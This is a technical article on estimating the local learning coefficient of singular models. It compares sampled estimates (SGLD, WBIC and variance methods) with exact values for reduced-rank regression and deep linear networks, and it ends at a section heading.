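# Testing estimates of the local learning coefficient on models where the exact value is known

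## What the learning coefficient is and how sampling estimates it

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number that describes how a model's loss behaves near one particular setting of its parameters. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, the loss measures how badly the model fits its data, and training is a search for parameters with a low loss. At some low points, changing any parameter raises the loss. A low point is degenerate if many parameters can shift, alone or in combination, with almost no effect on the loss. The LLC measures how degenerate a point is, and a lower value means the parameters can change more freely without raising the loss much.

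The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology founded with tools from algebraic geometry. Researchers now also use it to study neural networks. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, a network's estimated coefficient tends to jump at discrete moments in training, when a new piece of internal structure forms. These estimates come from random sampling, and for almost all neural networks nobody knows the true value. Mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficients of a few simpler models, chiefly linear ones, so anyone can check the sampling procedure on those models.

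### Volume scaling

Take a point w* where the loss L has a local minimum, and a small ball around it. L here is the population loss, the average over the whole distribution that the data come from and not just over the training sample. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of those parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero the volume shrinks too, and it does so according to a law that Watanabe found for the whole parameter space. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single parameter:

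V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is always a rational number. The constant c depends on how sharply the loss curves and does not affect λ. The whole number m is the multiplicity. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out, and a tolerance 16 times smaller gives a volume 16^λ times smaller. Halving an already small tolerance adds about λ bits to the information needed to specify the parameter.

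Two loss functions of two parameters illustrate the exponent λ. For the loss w1² + w2², the parameters with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. For the loss w1²·w2⁴, the condition is |w1|·w2² < √ε, which gives a cross-shaped region with long arms along the two axes. Within the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, the area of the cross is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the disc fills less than 0.01% of the square, while the cross fills 19%.

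For the surface w1²·w2², the same integration gives an area of √ε·(4 − 2 log ε), so λ = 1/2, and the log term makes the multiplicity m = 2. In any product of even powers, a parameter with exponent 2k contributes the candidate 1/(2k). The smallest candidate is λ, and the number of parameters that tie for smallest is m.

Most losses are not products of powers, but Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees a change of coordinates that turns a well-behaved loss into such a product near each point. The change stretches volume, and if the stretching factor contains a coordinate to the power h, that coordinate's candidate becomes (h + 1)/(2k). Algebraic geometers call the smallest candidate the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), so papers also use that name for λ. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) works through a small neural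 network with parameters a, b and c and the loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Four coordinate patches resolve it, giving λ = 3/4 and m = 1.

A model is regular if different parameters always produce different predictions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the predictions respond to parameter changes in each direction, is invertible everywhere. The loss of a regular model is a quadratic bowl near its minimum, so the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε. With d parameters, the volume of this ellipsoid is proportional to ε^(d/2). Every regular model therefore has λ = d/2 and m = 1, whatever its curvature. A regular model with three parameters, for example, has λ = 3/2. All other models, including neural networks, are singular. The learning coefficient of a singular model is at most d/2 and often strictly less, so 2λ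 acts as an effective parameter count.

### Local and global coefficients

The loss w1²·w2⁴ is zero along both axes, but the points on those axes are not equally degenerate. Near (0, 1), the factor w2⁴ is close to 1, so the loss is roughly w1² and the local coefficient is 1/2. Near (1, 0), the loss is roughly w2⁴ and the coefficient is 1/4, as it is at the origin. The global learning coefficient is the smallest local coefficient among the optimal parameters, here 1/4. To keep the local coefficient distinct from the global one, Lau and colleagues require that the ball in its definition contain no equally good parameter more degenerate than w* itself. For the point (0, 1), this means a radius below 1.

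Classical theory concerns the global learning coefficient λ. Bayesian statisticians compare models by the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the data after averaging over all its parameters. In Watanabe's theory, the negative logarithm of this probability for n data points is n times the lowest achievable loss plus λ log n, up to smaller terms. In a regular model the second term is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. A trained network sits at one point in a huge parameter space, and sampling near every global minimum would be infeasible, so work on networks uses the local coefficient. *Math for AI safety* notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not carry over directly to networks trained by gradient descent. λ(w*) is still a property of the loss surface, however training arrived at w*.

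### From a volume to an average loss

Nobody measures V(ε) directly in a million dimensions. The usable route goes through an average. Write K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) for the excess loss, let φ(w) be the prior, a starting distribution over parameters, and consider the integral

Z(t) = ∫ exp(−t·K(w)) φ(w) dw

For large t, only parameters with an excess loss of about 1/t or less contribute much, so Z(t) follows the volume law with 1/t in place of ε. That gives Z(t) ≈ C · t^(−λ) · (log t)^(m−1). Z(t) is also the normalising constant of the distribution with density proportional to φ(w)·exp(−t·K(w)), and the derivative of −log Z(t) is exactly the average of K under that distribution. Differentiating the approximation then yields

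t · E[K(w)] ≈ λ − (m−1)/log t

The average excess loss of samples from the distribution, multiplied by t, tends to λ as t grows. When m is above 1, it approaches λ from below, and only logarithmically. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, computed this product for the loss u²v² under a Gaussian prior at t = 10,000 and got 0.43, where the limit is 0.5.

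A quadratic loss has no such delay. Let K(u) = a·u² with one parameter and a flat prior. The density exp(−t·a·u²) is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2ta), so the average of a·u² is 1/(2t), and multiplying by t gives 1/2 at every t, whatever the curvature a. Each independent quadratic direction adds 1/2, which recovers d/2 for regular models. In physics this result is called equipartition, and *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) develops the parallel, including cases where a parameter contributes an amount other than 1/2.

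With real data the population loss L is out of reach, and one has only L_n, the average loss on n examples. Watanabe's theorem deals with the substitution. It concerns the tempered posterior, whose density is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nβ·L_n(w)). The number β is the inverse temperature; β = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior and a smaller β a more spread-out one. The product nβ now does the work of t. If β = 1/log n, the theorem implies that

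nβ · (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w0)) = λ + U·√(λ/(2 log n)) + a remainder of order 1/log n

where w0 is an optimal parameter and U is a random quantity with mean zero that depends on the dataset. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the variance of U is below 1. A coefficient of 100 and a million data points would put the standard deviation of the second term just under 2. The choice of β is a compromise. As n grows, nβ must go to infinity so that the samples close in on the low-loss region, and β itself must go to zero so that the noise of the particular dataset fades. For a million examples β is about 0.072 and nβ about 72,000.

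### The local estimator and its sampler

Watanabe's theorem covers a bounded set of parameters. To measure one point of a network, the set should be a small ball around w*, but confining a sampler to a ball in high dimension is awkward. Lau and colleagues replaced the wall with a spring. Their tempered posterior has density proportional to

exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

in which the localisation strength γ sets how hard a quadratic pull draws each sample back towards w*. The estimator is then

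λ̂(w*) = nβ · (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n

The estimate is the average rise in loss when the parameters are sampled near w*, multiplied by nβ. Later work on language models keeps this formula and treats n, β and γ as settings to choose, as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) does for transformers.

The expectation still needs samples. Lau and colleagues draw them with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), an algorithm that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It starts at w* and repeats one update:

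w ← w + (η/2)·[−nβ·∇L_b(w) + γ·(w* − w)] + Gaussian noise of variance η in each coordinate

Here η is the step size and L_b is the loss on a random batch of b examples. The first term in the bracket moves the parameters toward lower loss, the second pulls them back toward w*, and the noise spreads the samples over the low-loss region instead of letting them settle at a minimum. Each step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training. Computing the gradient also gives the batch loss, so the procedure uses the running average of the batch loss in place of L_n.

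The chain starts at a minimum, so its first losses are too low. The loss climbs for a while and then levels off, and only the level stretch represents the tempered posterior. The early part, called the burn-in, must be discarded because including it in the average would bias λ̂ downwards. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90 per cent of every chain in their tests on linear networks.

### Where the guarantee stops

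Between Watanabe's theorem and the number that a computer prints lie three substitutions, and each removes part of the proof.

As Cai points out, a Gaussian pull discourages distant parameters without excluding any, so the sampled distribution is no longer confined to the theorem's bounded neighbourhood. Lau and colleagues argue that Watanabe's proof extends to the pulled distribution with some coefficient in place of λ, and they conjecture that this coefficient equals λ(w*) under suitable conditions on γ. The loss w1²·w2⁴ shows why the conditions matter. Suppose the pull is centred on (0, 1), where the local coefficient is 1/2. However strong the pull, a little probability remains near the more degenerate line w2 = 0. That line's share of the probability grows with nβ, so for a fixed γ the estimate tends to the global value, 1/4. The line begins to dominate when nβ reaches roughly exp(2γ).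 With γ = 1 this happens almost immediately, but with γ = 100 no dataset would ever be large enough, and the estimate would stay local. A real chain is also finite and may never travel that far. Which region SGLD covers in practice is an open question, and Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, regard it as central to explaining why the method works at all.

A gradient computed on a batch of a few hundred examples is a noisy version of the full gradient, and its noise adds to the noise that the algorithm injects on purpose. Sampling is then no longer formally guaranteed to be unbiased, which Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, accept in exchange for speed.

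The last substitution is the finite step. Langevin dynamics samples the right distribution only in the limit of infinitely small steps. Older samplers correct the error with an accept-or-reject test after each move, but SGLD omits the test, which takes a lot of computation and works poorly with batches. In Cai's calculation, a moderate step size gives an estimate of 0.526 even for the one-dimensional quadratic, whose exact value is 1/2. The theory is weaker for degenerate losses. Proofs that SGLD converges typically assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with N weight matrices is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more matrices the gradient grows at least cubically. Known results show that uncorrected Langevin sampling with full gradients can diverge when the gradient grows this fast.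 The usual convergence proofs therefore don't cover deep linear networks, the models whose coefficients are best understood.

A smaller departure from the theory is that, in applications, w* is the point that training reached, so the same data are used to find w* and to estimate the learning coefficient there. A test on a model with a known optimum can avoid this by starting the chain at the true optimum.

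### Grading against a known answer

Without a proof, the evidence has to be empirical, and most of the obvious checks cannot detect a bias. A loss curve that has levelled off suggests that the chain has settled, but it may have settled into a distorted distribution. Independent runs can agree and still be wrong, because they all use the same step size and the same pull toward the trained parameters, and so share the same error. Furman and Lau made this criticism of the first evidence for the SGLD estimator, which was correct values on two-parameter toy models and low variance across runs on a model of about two million parameters. Neither result showed whether the estimates for large networks were accurate.

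Only a comparison with the true λ can show whether an estimate is accurate, but the true value is rarely known. Computing it in general requires resolving the singularities of the loss, which is intractable for most models. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) gave what they believe is the first algorithm that computes λ for every polynomial loss in two variables, partly as a way to calibrate samplers. For models of realistic size, the known values come from reduced-rank regression (linear regression through a narrow middle layer) and from deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between.

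Lau and colleagues and Hitchcock and Hoogland report the outcome of such comparisons as a relative error:

relative error = (λ − λ̂)/λ

For every relative error below, a positive value means that the estimate is too low, and a negative value means that it is too high. If the true coefficient is 100, an estimate of 90 has a relative error of +0.10 and an estimate of 130 has a relative error of −0.30. An estimate of zero has an error of +1, and only a negative estimate has a higher one, which can occur when the chain moves into a region of lower loss than its starting point. The error has no lower bound, and a chain that diverges can produce a negative error of any size.

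## Exact values: reduced-rank regression in 2005, deep linear networks in 2024

Computing a learning coefficient exactly requires an explicit change of coordinates, which Hironaka's theorem proves to exist but does not construct. For a family of models, such as all linear networks, the change of coordinates must work at every size. Miki Aoyagi of Nihon University in Tokyo found the exact coefficients for the two families that matter most for testing samplers: reduced-rank regression, with Watanabe, in 2005, and linear networks of any depth in 2024.

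### Resolution of singularities

The usual method is the blow-up, a substitution that replaces a singular point with all the directions from which one can approach it. Blowing up the origin of a plane with coordinates x and y uses the substitution y = x·y′ in one patch and x = x′·y in another, and together the two patches cover every direction. The first substitution scales area by a factor |x| and the second by |y|. The power of the coordinate in this factor is the h in the candidate (h + 1)/(2k), where 2k is the power of the same coordinate in the loss.

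The function K = x² + y⁴ takes two rounds. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, resolves a loss of this shape, which arises from a mixture of two binomial distributions:

- With y = x·y′, K becomes x²·(1 + x²y′⁴). The bracket never reaches zero, so it behaves like a constant. The candidate from x is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.
- With x = x′·y, K becomes y²·(x′² + y²). This bracket is still zero at x′ = y = 0, so that point requires a second blow-up.
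- Substituting x′ = x″·y there gives y⁴·(x″² + 1). The two substitutions together stretch area by y², so the candidate is (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4.
- Substituting y = x′·y″ instead gives x′⁴·y″²·(1 + y″²) with a stretching factor of x′²·y″. The candidates are 3/4 and 1.

The smallest candidate is 3/4, and only one coordinate in any patch attains it, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1. A rough estimate of area gives the same λ. The region where x² + y⁴ is below ε is about ε^(1/2) wide and ε^(1/4) high, so its area is about ε^(3/4).

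Most losses do not allow such a count, and the blow-ups can go wrong. Each one may leave new unresolved points, and the outcome depends on where one places the next. *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Hirose, 2023) describes a natural rule, always picking the variables with the lowest powers, and reports that for some polynomials it never finishes. For two variables, the algorithm by Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues does finish, in a number of steps that grows at most with the square of the polynomial's degree. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) names two further obstacles for learning models in general: the points to resolve are not isolated, and the powers in the polynomial do not by themselves determine the answer.

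Hirose lists three rules that make some larger problems manageable. If one loss always lies between two fixed positive multiples of another, both have the same λ and m. If a loss is a sum of two parts with no parameters in common, their coefficients add. If a loss is a product of two such parts, λ is the smaller of the two coefficients. By the first rule, the distribution of the inputs does not affect λ or m for a linear model, as long as the inputs vary in every direction.

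### Two 2×2 matrices

In reduced-rank regression, the output is y = BAx plus Gaussian noise, where the matrix A maps the input to the middle layer and B maps the middle layer to the output. The smallest interesting example has two 2×2 matrices and a true function that is zero everywhere. This model has eight parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 4. Up to constant factors, the loss is the sum of the squares of the four entries of BA, so it is zero whenever BA = 0.

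Blowing up the set A = 0 once resolves almost all of the singularity. Write A = u·A′, where A′ has the rows (1, p) and (q, w). This patch covers the matrices whose top-left entry is the largest in absolute value, and the other three patches follow by symmetry. Since u multiplies three free entries, the stretching factor is u³. The loss becomes u² times the sum of squares of the entries of BA′.

The first column of BA′ has the entries e1 = b11 + q·b12 and e2 = b21 + q·b22. Use e1 and e2 as coordinates in place of b11 and b21, and use t = w − pq in place of w. These replacements do not stretch volume. The second column becomes p·e1 + t·b12 and p·e2 + t·b22. Because e1 and e2 already appear on their own in the first column, the first rule permits dropping their multiples from the second. What remains is

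u² · [e1² + e2² + t²·(b12² + b22²)]

The squares e1² and e2² contribute 1/2 each. In the last term, t² has coefficient 1/2 and b12² + b22² has coefficient 1, so their product has the smaller coefficient, 1/2. The bracket therefore has coefficient 3/2. The factor u², with its stretching factor u³, gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The smaller of 3/2 and 2 is 3/2, so λ = 3/2, with m = 1.

The same number has a geometric explanation. The product BA is zero if A = 0 or if B = 0, and each case imposes four conditions on the parameters. It is also zero if both matrices have rank one and B sends the direction that A produces to zero. That takes only three conditions, one for A to lose a rank and two for B to send the remaining direction to zero. Half of three is 3/2.

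### The 2005 formula

Aoyagi and Watanabe published the general result in *Neural Networks*. Let the input have width d0, the middle layer d1 and the output d2, so that the model has d1·(d0 + d2) parameters. Let r be the rank of the true matrix, which is the number of independent directions it carries from input to output. The model must be able to represent the true matrix, so r cannot exceed d1. The excess widths Δ0 = d0 − r, Δ1 = d1 − r and Δ2 = d2 − r are the dimensions each layer has beyond the r that the true matrix uses.

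A change of coordinates splits the loss into two independent parts. One is a plain sum of r(d0 + d2) − r² squares, each worth 1/2, for fitting the true function. The other is the squared size of a leftover product B′A′, where A′ has Δ1 rows and Δ0 columns and B′ has Δ2 rows and Δ1 columns. This leftover product has to be zero, as in the 2×2 example. Hirose gives the theorem as a minimum over a whole number s, from 0 to the smaller of Δ0 and Δ1:

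λ = ½ · min over s of [ r(d0 + d2) − r² + s·Δ2 + (Δ0 − s)(Δ1 − s) ]

Here s can be read as the rank of A′. A′ has rank s when (Δ0 − s)(Δ1 − s) conditions hold, and B′ maps the s-dimensional image of A′ to zero when another s·Δ2 conditions hold. For two 2×2 matrices and a true function of zero, s = 0, 1 and 2 give 4, 3 and 4 conditions in total. The minimum is 3, and λ is half of that, so λ = 3/2 again.

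The bracket is quadratic in s, and the place where its lowest point falls separates five cases. With Q = 2·d0·d2 + 2(d1 + r)(d0 + d2) − (d1 + r)² − d0² − d2², they are:

| Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| d0 + d1 < d2 + r (wide output) | (d0·d1 − d1·r + d2·r)/2 | 1 |
| d1 + d2 < d0 + r (wide input) | (d1·d2 − d1·r + d0·r)/2 | 1 |
| d0 + d2 < d1 + r (wide middle layer) | d0·d2/2 | 1 |
| none of these, and d0 + d1 + d2 + r is even | Q/8 | 1 |
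| none of these, and d0 + d1 + d2 + r is odd | (Q + 1)/8 | 2 |

In the last case, the quadratic has its lowest point halfway between two whole numbers, so two values of s tie and the multiplicity is 2.

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, tabulate the values for three inputs and five outputs, and the cases above match them. With a middle layer of width 3, λ is 9/2, 11/2, 13/2 and 15/2 as the true rank rises from 0 to 3. Even at full rank, λ is well below 12, half the parameter count, because inserting any invertible 3×3 matrix and its inverse between B and A doesn't change the function. This accounts for 9 of the 24 parameter directions, and half of the remaining 15 is 15/2.

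Widening the middle layer soon stops increasing the learning coefficient. For five inputs, five outputs and a true rank of 2, an example that Hirose also plots, the formula gives 8, 9.5, 10.5, 11.5, 12, 12.5 and 12.5 as the middle width goes from 2 to 8. Half the parameter count rises from 10 to 40 over the same range. The maximum of 12.5 is the coefficient of ordinary linear regression with a single 5×5 matrix.

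The coefficient λ depends on the true distribution as well as on the model. This made choosing a rank by marginal likelihood circular, because statisticians needed λ to compare the ranks and the true rank to compute λ. Drton and Plummer's criterion avoids this by averaging over the possible true ranks. The problem doesn't arise when testing a sampler, because the tester chooses the true matrix and knows its rank.

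### The 2024 theorem

A deep linear network with N weight matrices computes y = W_N···W_2·W_1·x, and reduced-rank regression is the case N = 2. Adding layers gives no new functions, since the product is always a single matrix, but it makes the set of optimal parameters much more complicated. Lau and colleagues point out that most earlier exact results were decades old.

Aoyagi's paper, *Consideration on the learning efficiency of multiple-layered neural networks with linear units* (2024), gives the global learning coefficient for any widths d0, d1, …, dN and any true rank r. Individual optimal parameters can have higher local values. As before, let Δi = di − r. The theorem picks out a set Σ of layers with relatively small excess widths. If Σ contains ℓ + 1 layers and S is the sum of their excess widths, Σ must satisfy three conditions:

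1. Every excess width in Σ is smaller than every excess width outside it.
2. S ≥ ℓ·Δi for every layer i in Σ.
3. S < ℓ·Δi for every layer i outside Σ.

Let c be S/ℓ rounded up to a whole number, and let a = S − ℓ(c − 1), which lies between 1 and ℓ. Then

λ = ½·[r(d0 + dN) − r²] + ¼·[S²/ℓ + a(ℓ − a)/ℓ − (sum of Δi² over Σ)]

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1

The first bracket is the part of λ that comes from fitting the true function, as in the 2005 result, and the second is the part that comes from making the leftover product zero. If some layer has width exactly r, the leftover product is automatically zero, so the second bracket vanishes and m = 1. Aoyagi's 2025 paper extends the theorem to networks that add a bias vector (a constant offset) at every layer. The biases raise λ by half the output width, however many layers there are.

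One can find Σ by sorting the excess widths in increasing order and starting with the two smallest, so that ℓ = 1. If the next width is at most S/ℓ, one adds it to the set and updates S and ℓ. This repeats until a width exceeds S/ℓ or no layers remain. The resulting set is the only one that satisfies the three conditions.

Published versions of the third condition disagree. Furman and Lau print it as S < ℓ times the minimum excess width outside Σ, while Hitchcock and Hoogland print the maximum. Aoyagi requires the inequality for each layer outside the set, so the minimum is correct. The difference can change the value of λ. For three matrices with layer widths 3, 3, 4 and 100 and a true function of zero, the sorting procedure stops at {3, 3, 4}, which gives λ = 4. With the maximum, {3, 3} would also qualify, because 6 is less than 100, and it would give λ = 4.5. The error does not affect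 Hitchcock and Hoogland's experiments, because all their layers have the same width, so Σ contains every layer and there are none outside it for the third condition to restrict.

The theorem agrees with the 2005 formula where both apply. For two 2×2 matrices and a true function of zero, all three excess widths are 2 and Σ contains all of them, so ℓ = 2, S = 6, c = 3 and a = 2. This gives λ = ¼·(36/2 + 0 − 12) = 3/2, with m = 1. If one of three layers has an excess width larger than those of the other two combined, Σ contains only those two. The second part of λ is then half the product of their excess widths, which matches the first three rows of the table.

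Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) wanted to understand this complicated formula, and in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* they found a simple meaning for it. They proved that λ is half the codimension of the set of optimal parameters, where the codimension is the number of independent conditions that define the set's largest piece. In the 2×2 example, there were three such conditions. They also proved that the codimension for a leftover product of zero does not depend on the order of the layers, which surprised them because reordering the widths changes even the number of parameters.

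For a general loss, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. The function x² + y⁴ is zero only at the origin, which has codimension 2 in the plane, but its coefficient is 3/4 rather than 1 because the fourth power makes the function flatter there. The global coefficient of a deep linear network equals half the codimension of its zero-loss set, so Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call these networks "mildly singular". The models with the best-understood coefficients therefore cover only one kind of degeneracy.

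### Equal widths and ten million parameters

The formula becomes much simpler when all N matrices have size d×d. Every excess width is then Δ = d − r, and Σ contains all N + 1 layers. So ℓ = N, S = (N + 1)Δ, and the sum of squares is (N + 1)Δ². Suppose that N divides Δ. Then S/ℓ is a whole number, a = N, and the term a(ℓ − a)/ℓ vanishes. The second part of λ is

¼·[(N + 1)²Δ²/N − (N + 1)Δ²] = (N + 1)Δ²/(4N)

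Adding the first part, with d0 = dN = d, gives

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N)

If dividing d − r by N leaves a nonzero remainder b, the formula for the learning coefficient has an extra term b(N − b)/(4N), which is at most N/16, and the multiplicity is b(N − b) + 1 instead of 1.

A network of ten 1000×1000 matrices has ten million parameters. If the true rank is 300, the first part of λ is 300 × 1700/2 = 255,000. The excess width, 700, is divisible by 10, so the second part is 11 × 490,000/40 = 134,750, and λ = 389,750. A regular model with ten million parameters would have λ = 5,000,000, almost thirteen times as much. The optimal set has codimension 779,500, so its largest piece has more than 9.2 million dimensions.

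The value for the ten-matrix network is also lower than the coefficient of a single 1000×1000 matrix, which is a regular model with λ = 500,000. With the width and true rank fixed, the formula gives:

| Matrices N | Parameters | λ | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 2 million | 438,750 | 1 million |
| 10 | 10 million | 389,750 | 5 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 378,725 | 50 million |
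| 700 | 700 million | 377,675 | 350 million |

The order result of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi helps explain why λ falls with depth. The position of an extra layer does not matter for the leftover product, so we can put its matrix last. Every combination of the earlier matrices that gave zero still gives zero after one more multiplication, and new combinations can give zero too. The number of conditions therefore cannot rise.

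λ stops falling once N reaches d − r, which is 700 matrices in the example. From there, the second part of λ stays at (d − r)(d − r + 1)/4. Depth does not lower the first part, and if the true matrix has full rank, λ is d²/2 at every depth. Aoyagi regards the fall in λ as one theoretical reason why deep linear networks are effective, since a lower coefficient means better predictions in Bayesian learning. By the formula, depth gives this advantage only when the true function has a lower rank than the layers allow, and most of it comes from the first few matrices.

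Furman and Lau plotted the exact coefficients of many random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers, and λ also fell with depth. However, they drew the widths at random between 100 and 2000, and the true rank from zero up to the narrowest width. A deeper network is more likely to contain a narrow layer, which limits the rank and also enters Σ. Their plot therefore combines the effects of depth and narrow layers, while the equal-width formula isolates depth.

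## 2013 to 2019: the first sampled estimates checked against known values

In a 2013 *Journal of Machine Learning Research* paper, Watanabe checked sampled estimates of the learning coefficient λ against the exact values for reduced-rank regression, which had been published eight years earlier. The paper was mainly about a way to compute the marginal likelihood of a singular model with little computation. The same calculation also yields λ.

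### One temperature instead of many

Let F be the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, and let E_β be an average over the tempered posterior with inverse temperature β. An exact identity links the two:

F = ∫ E_β[n·L_n(w)] dβ, with β running from 0 to 1

Computing F this way requires separate samples at each of many temperatures. However, the average E_β[n·L_n] falls steadily as β rises, so it equals F at exactly one β. For large n, the average is roughly n·L_n(w0) + λ/β and F is roughly n·L_n(w0) + λ log n, so the two agree when β = 1/log n, whatever the value of λ. Watanabe proved that the exact β approaches 1/log n, and named the average total loss at β = 1/log n the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which can be estimated with one chain. The local estimator of Lau and colleagues uses the same temperature.

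Extracting λ from this average means removing n·L_n(w0), which nobody knows for real data. Watanabe cancelled it by subtracting the averages at two temperatures:

λ̂ = (E_β1[n·L_n] − E_β2[n·L_n]) / (1/β1 − 1/β2)

with β1 = 1/log n and β2 = 1.5/log n. The second average doesn't need a second chain. Weighting each sample from the first chain by exp(−(β2 − β1)·n·L_n) turns an average at β1 into an average at β2.

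### Reduced-rank regression with 12 to 72 parameters

Watanabe's test used six inputs, six outputs and a true matrix of rank 3, with output noise of standard deviation 0.1. The middle layer ranged from 1 to 6 units, so the largest model had 72 parameters. The 2012 preprint reports results for 100 datasets of 500 examples each. Watanabe sampled with the Metropolis method, which proposes a small random change to the parameters and then accepts or rejects it, so that a long enough chain samples the target distribution. He discarded the first 50,000 proposals and then kept one parameter setting in every 100 until he had 2,000.

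| Middle width | True λ | m | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9.93 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 1 | 13.44 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 15 | 2 | 14.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 16 | 1 | 15.74 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 17 | 2 | 16.53 | 0.88 |

The estimate of 16.53 for the widest model is well below 36, half its parameter count, which clearly shows the degeneracy. Estimates from a single dataset were typically 3 to 5 per cent away from the true value.

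The first three rows (widths 1 to 3) are an easier test because λ there is half the number of directions that change the function, as in a regular model. The extra degeneracy appears only when the middle layer is wider than the true rank, and there the mean estimate is 1.6 to 2.8 per cent too low. With 100 datasets, these shortfalls are about four or five standard errors, so chance does not explain them. Watanabe attributes them to terms that grow more slowly than log n, including a log log n term when m = 2. At width 5, where m = 1, the mean estimate was still 0.26 too low, almost as much as at width 4, so the multiplicity cannot be the only cause.

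### Using the variance of the loss

Subtracting two averages has a cost. If the temperatures are close together, the estimator divides a small, noisy difference by a small number. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, let the gap between the temperatures shrink to zero, which turns the difference into a derivative. The derivative of an average loss with respect to β is minus its variance, so the estimator becomes

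λ̂ = β² · Var_β[n·L_n(w)], with β = 1/log n

The volume law implies that when m = 1 and dataset noise is negligible, the scaled excess loss n·β·K(w) follows a gamma distribution with shape λ, whose mean and variance both equal λ. The variance therefore gives an estimate of λ. Adding a constant to the loss does not change its variance, so this estimator needs neither w0 nor a second temperature.

Imai's first test used a mixture of two normal distributions with unit variance, fitted to data from a single normal distribution. The model has three parameters, the mixing weight and the two means, and its exact λ is 3/4. Imai ran 1,000 simulations at each sample size, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses gradients to make long moves. The table gives the mean estimates, with standard deviations in brackets.

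| Estimator | Chains | n = 50 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 0.835 (0.138) | 0.764 (0.139) |
| Difference, β2 = 1.1/log n | 2 | 0.841 (1.023) | 0.798 (0.887) |
| Difference, β2 = 2/log n | 2 | 0.863 (0.154) | 0.777 (0.137) |
| Difference, β2 = 11/log n | 2 | 0.877 (0.109) | 0.778 (0.088) |
| Difference by reweighting, β2 = 2/log n | 1 | 1.148 (0.151) | 1.026 (0.131) |

The variance estimator had the smallest bias of the methods that use one or two chains, 11 per cent at 50 examples and 2 per cent at 1,000. Its spread did not shrink with more data. Averaging the estimates from 100 independent datasets cut the standard deviation to 0.013 and left the mean at 0.763, but this requires drawing fresh data from a known distribution.

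The sampler is probably not the cause of the overestimate at small n. Drton and Plummer had studied the same mixture without a Markov chain, averaging the likelihood over ten million draws from the prior. They plotted twice the logarithm of the marginal likelihood against log n for 50 to 100 examples, where theory predicts a slope of −2λ = −1.5. The fitted slope was −1.62, which corresponds to a λ of 0.81. Imai's variance estimates for 50 and 100 examples are 0.835 and 0.817, so two unrelated methods overestimate λ by nearly the same amount at the same sample sizes.

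Imai's estimates from the reweighting shortcut are far too high, which is harder to explain. With β2 = 1.1/log n, their mean at n = 1,000 was 1.430, with a standard deviation of 0.833. Imai suggests that the approximation causes the bias. But when the two values of β are this close, the reweighted difference is algebraically almost the same as the variance of the same samples, so it should have been near 0.76 with a similarly small spread. Something other than the reweighting formula may have raised these estimates. Watanabe's reduced-rank test used the shortcut without any such excess.

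Takio and Suzuki (2025) later repeated the comparison in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, using 750 examples and a mixture of two Poisson distributions, again with a true value of 0.75. The variance estimator averaged 0.754 with a standard deviation of 0.13. Watanabe's difference with β2 = 1.5/log n averaged 0.777 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Raising β2 to 5/log n reduced the standard deviation to 0.09 with little change in the mean, but raising it to 1000/log n increased the mean to 0.808. Takio and Suzuki's own estimator subtracts the loss of the posterior-averaged predictions on the same data, so it does not need a second inverse temperature of order 1/log n. It averaged 0.758 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

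They also found that the variance estimator is more sensitive to outliers than their own. In one run on a mixture with a true value of 1.25, the chain spent some time at parameters that fit very poorly, and the variance estimator gave 4.07 while theirs gave 1.59. A variance squares each deviation, so its error grows quadratically with the size of an outlier, while the error of an average grows only linearly.

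### Reduced-rank regression again, and a model with only bounds

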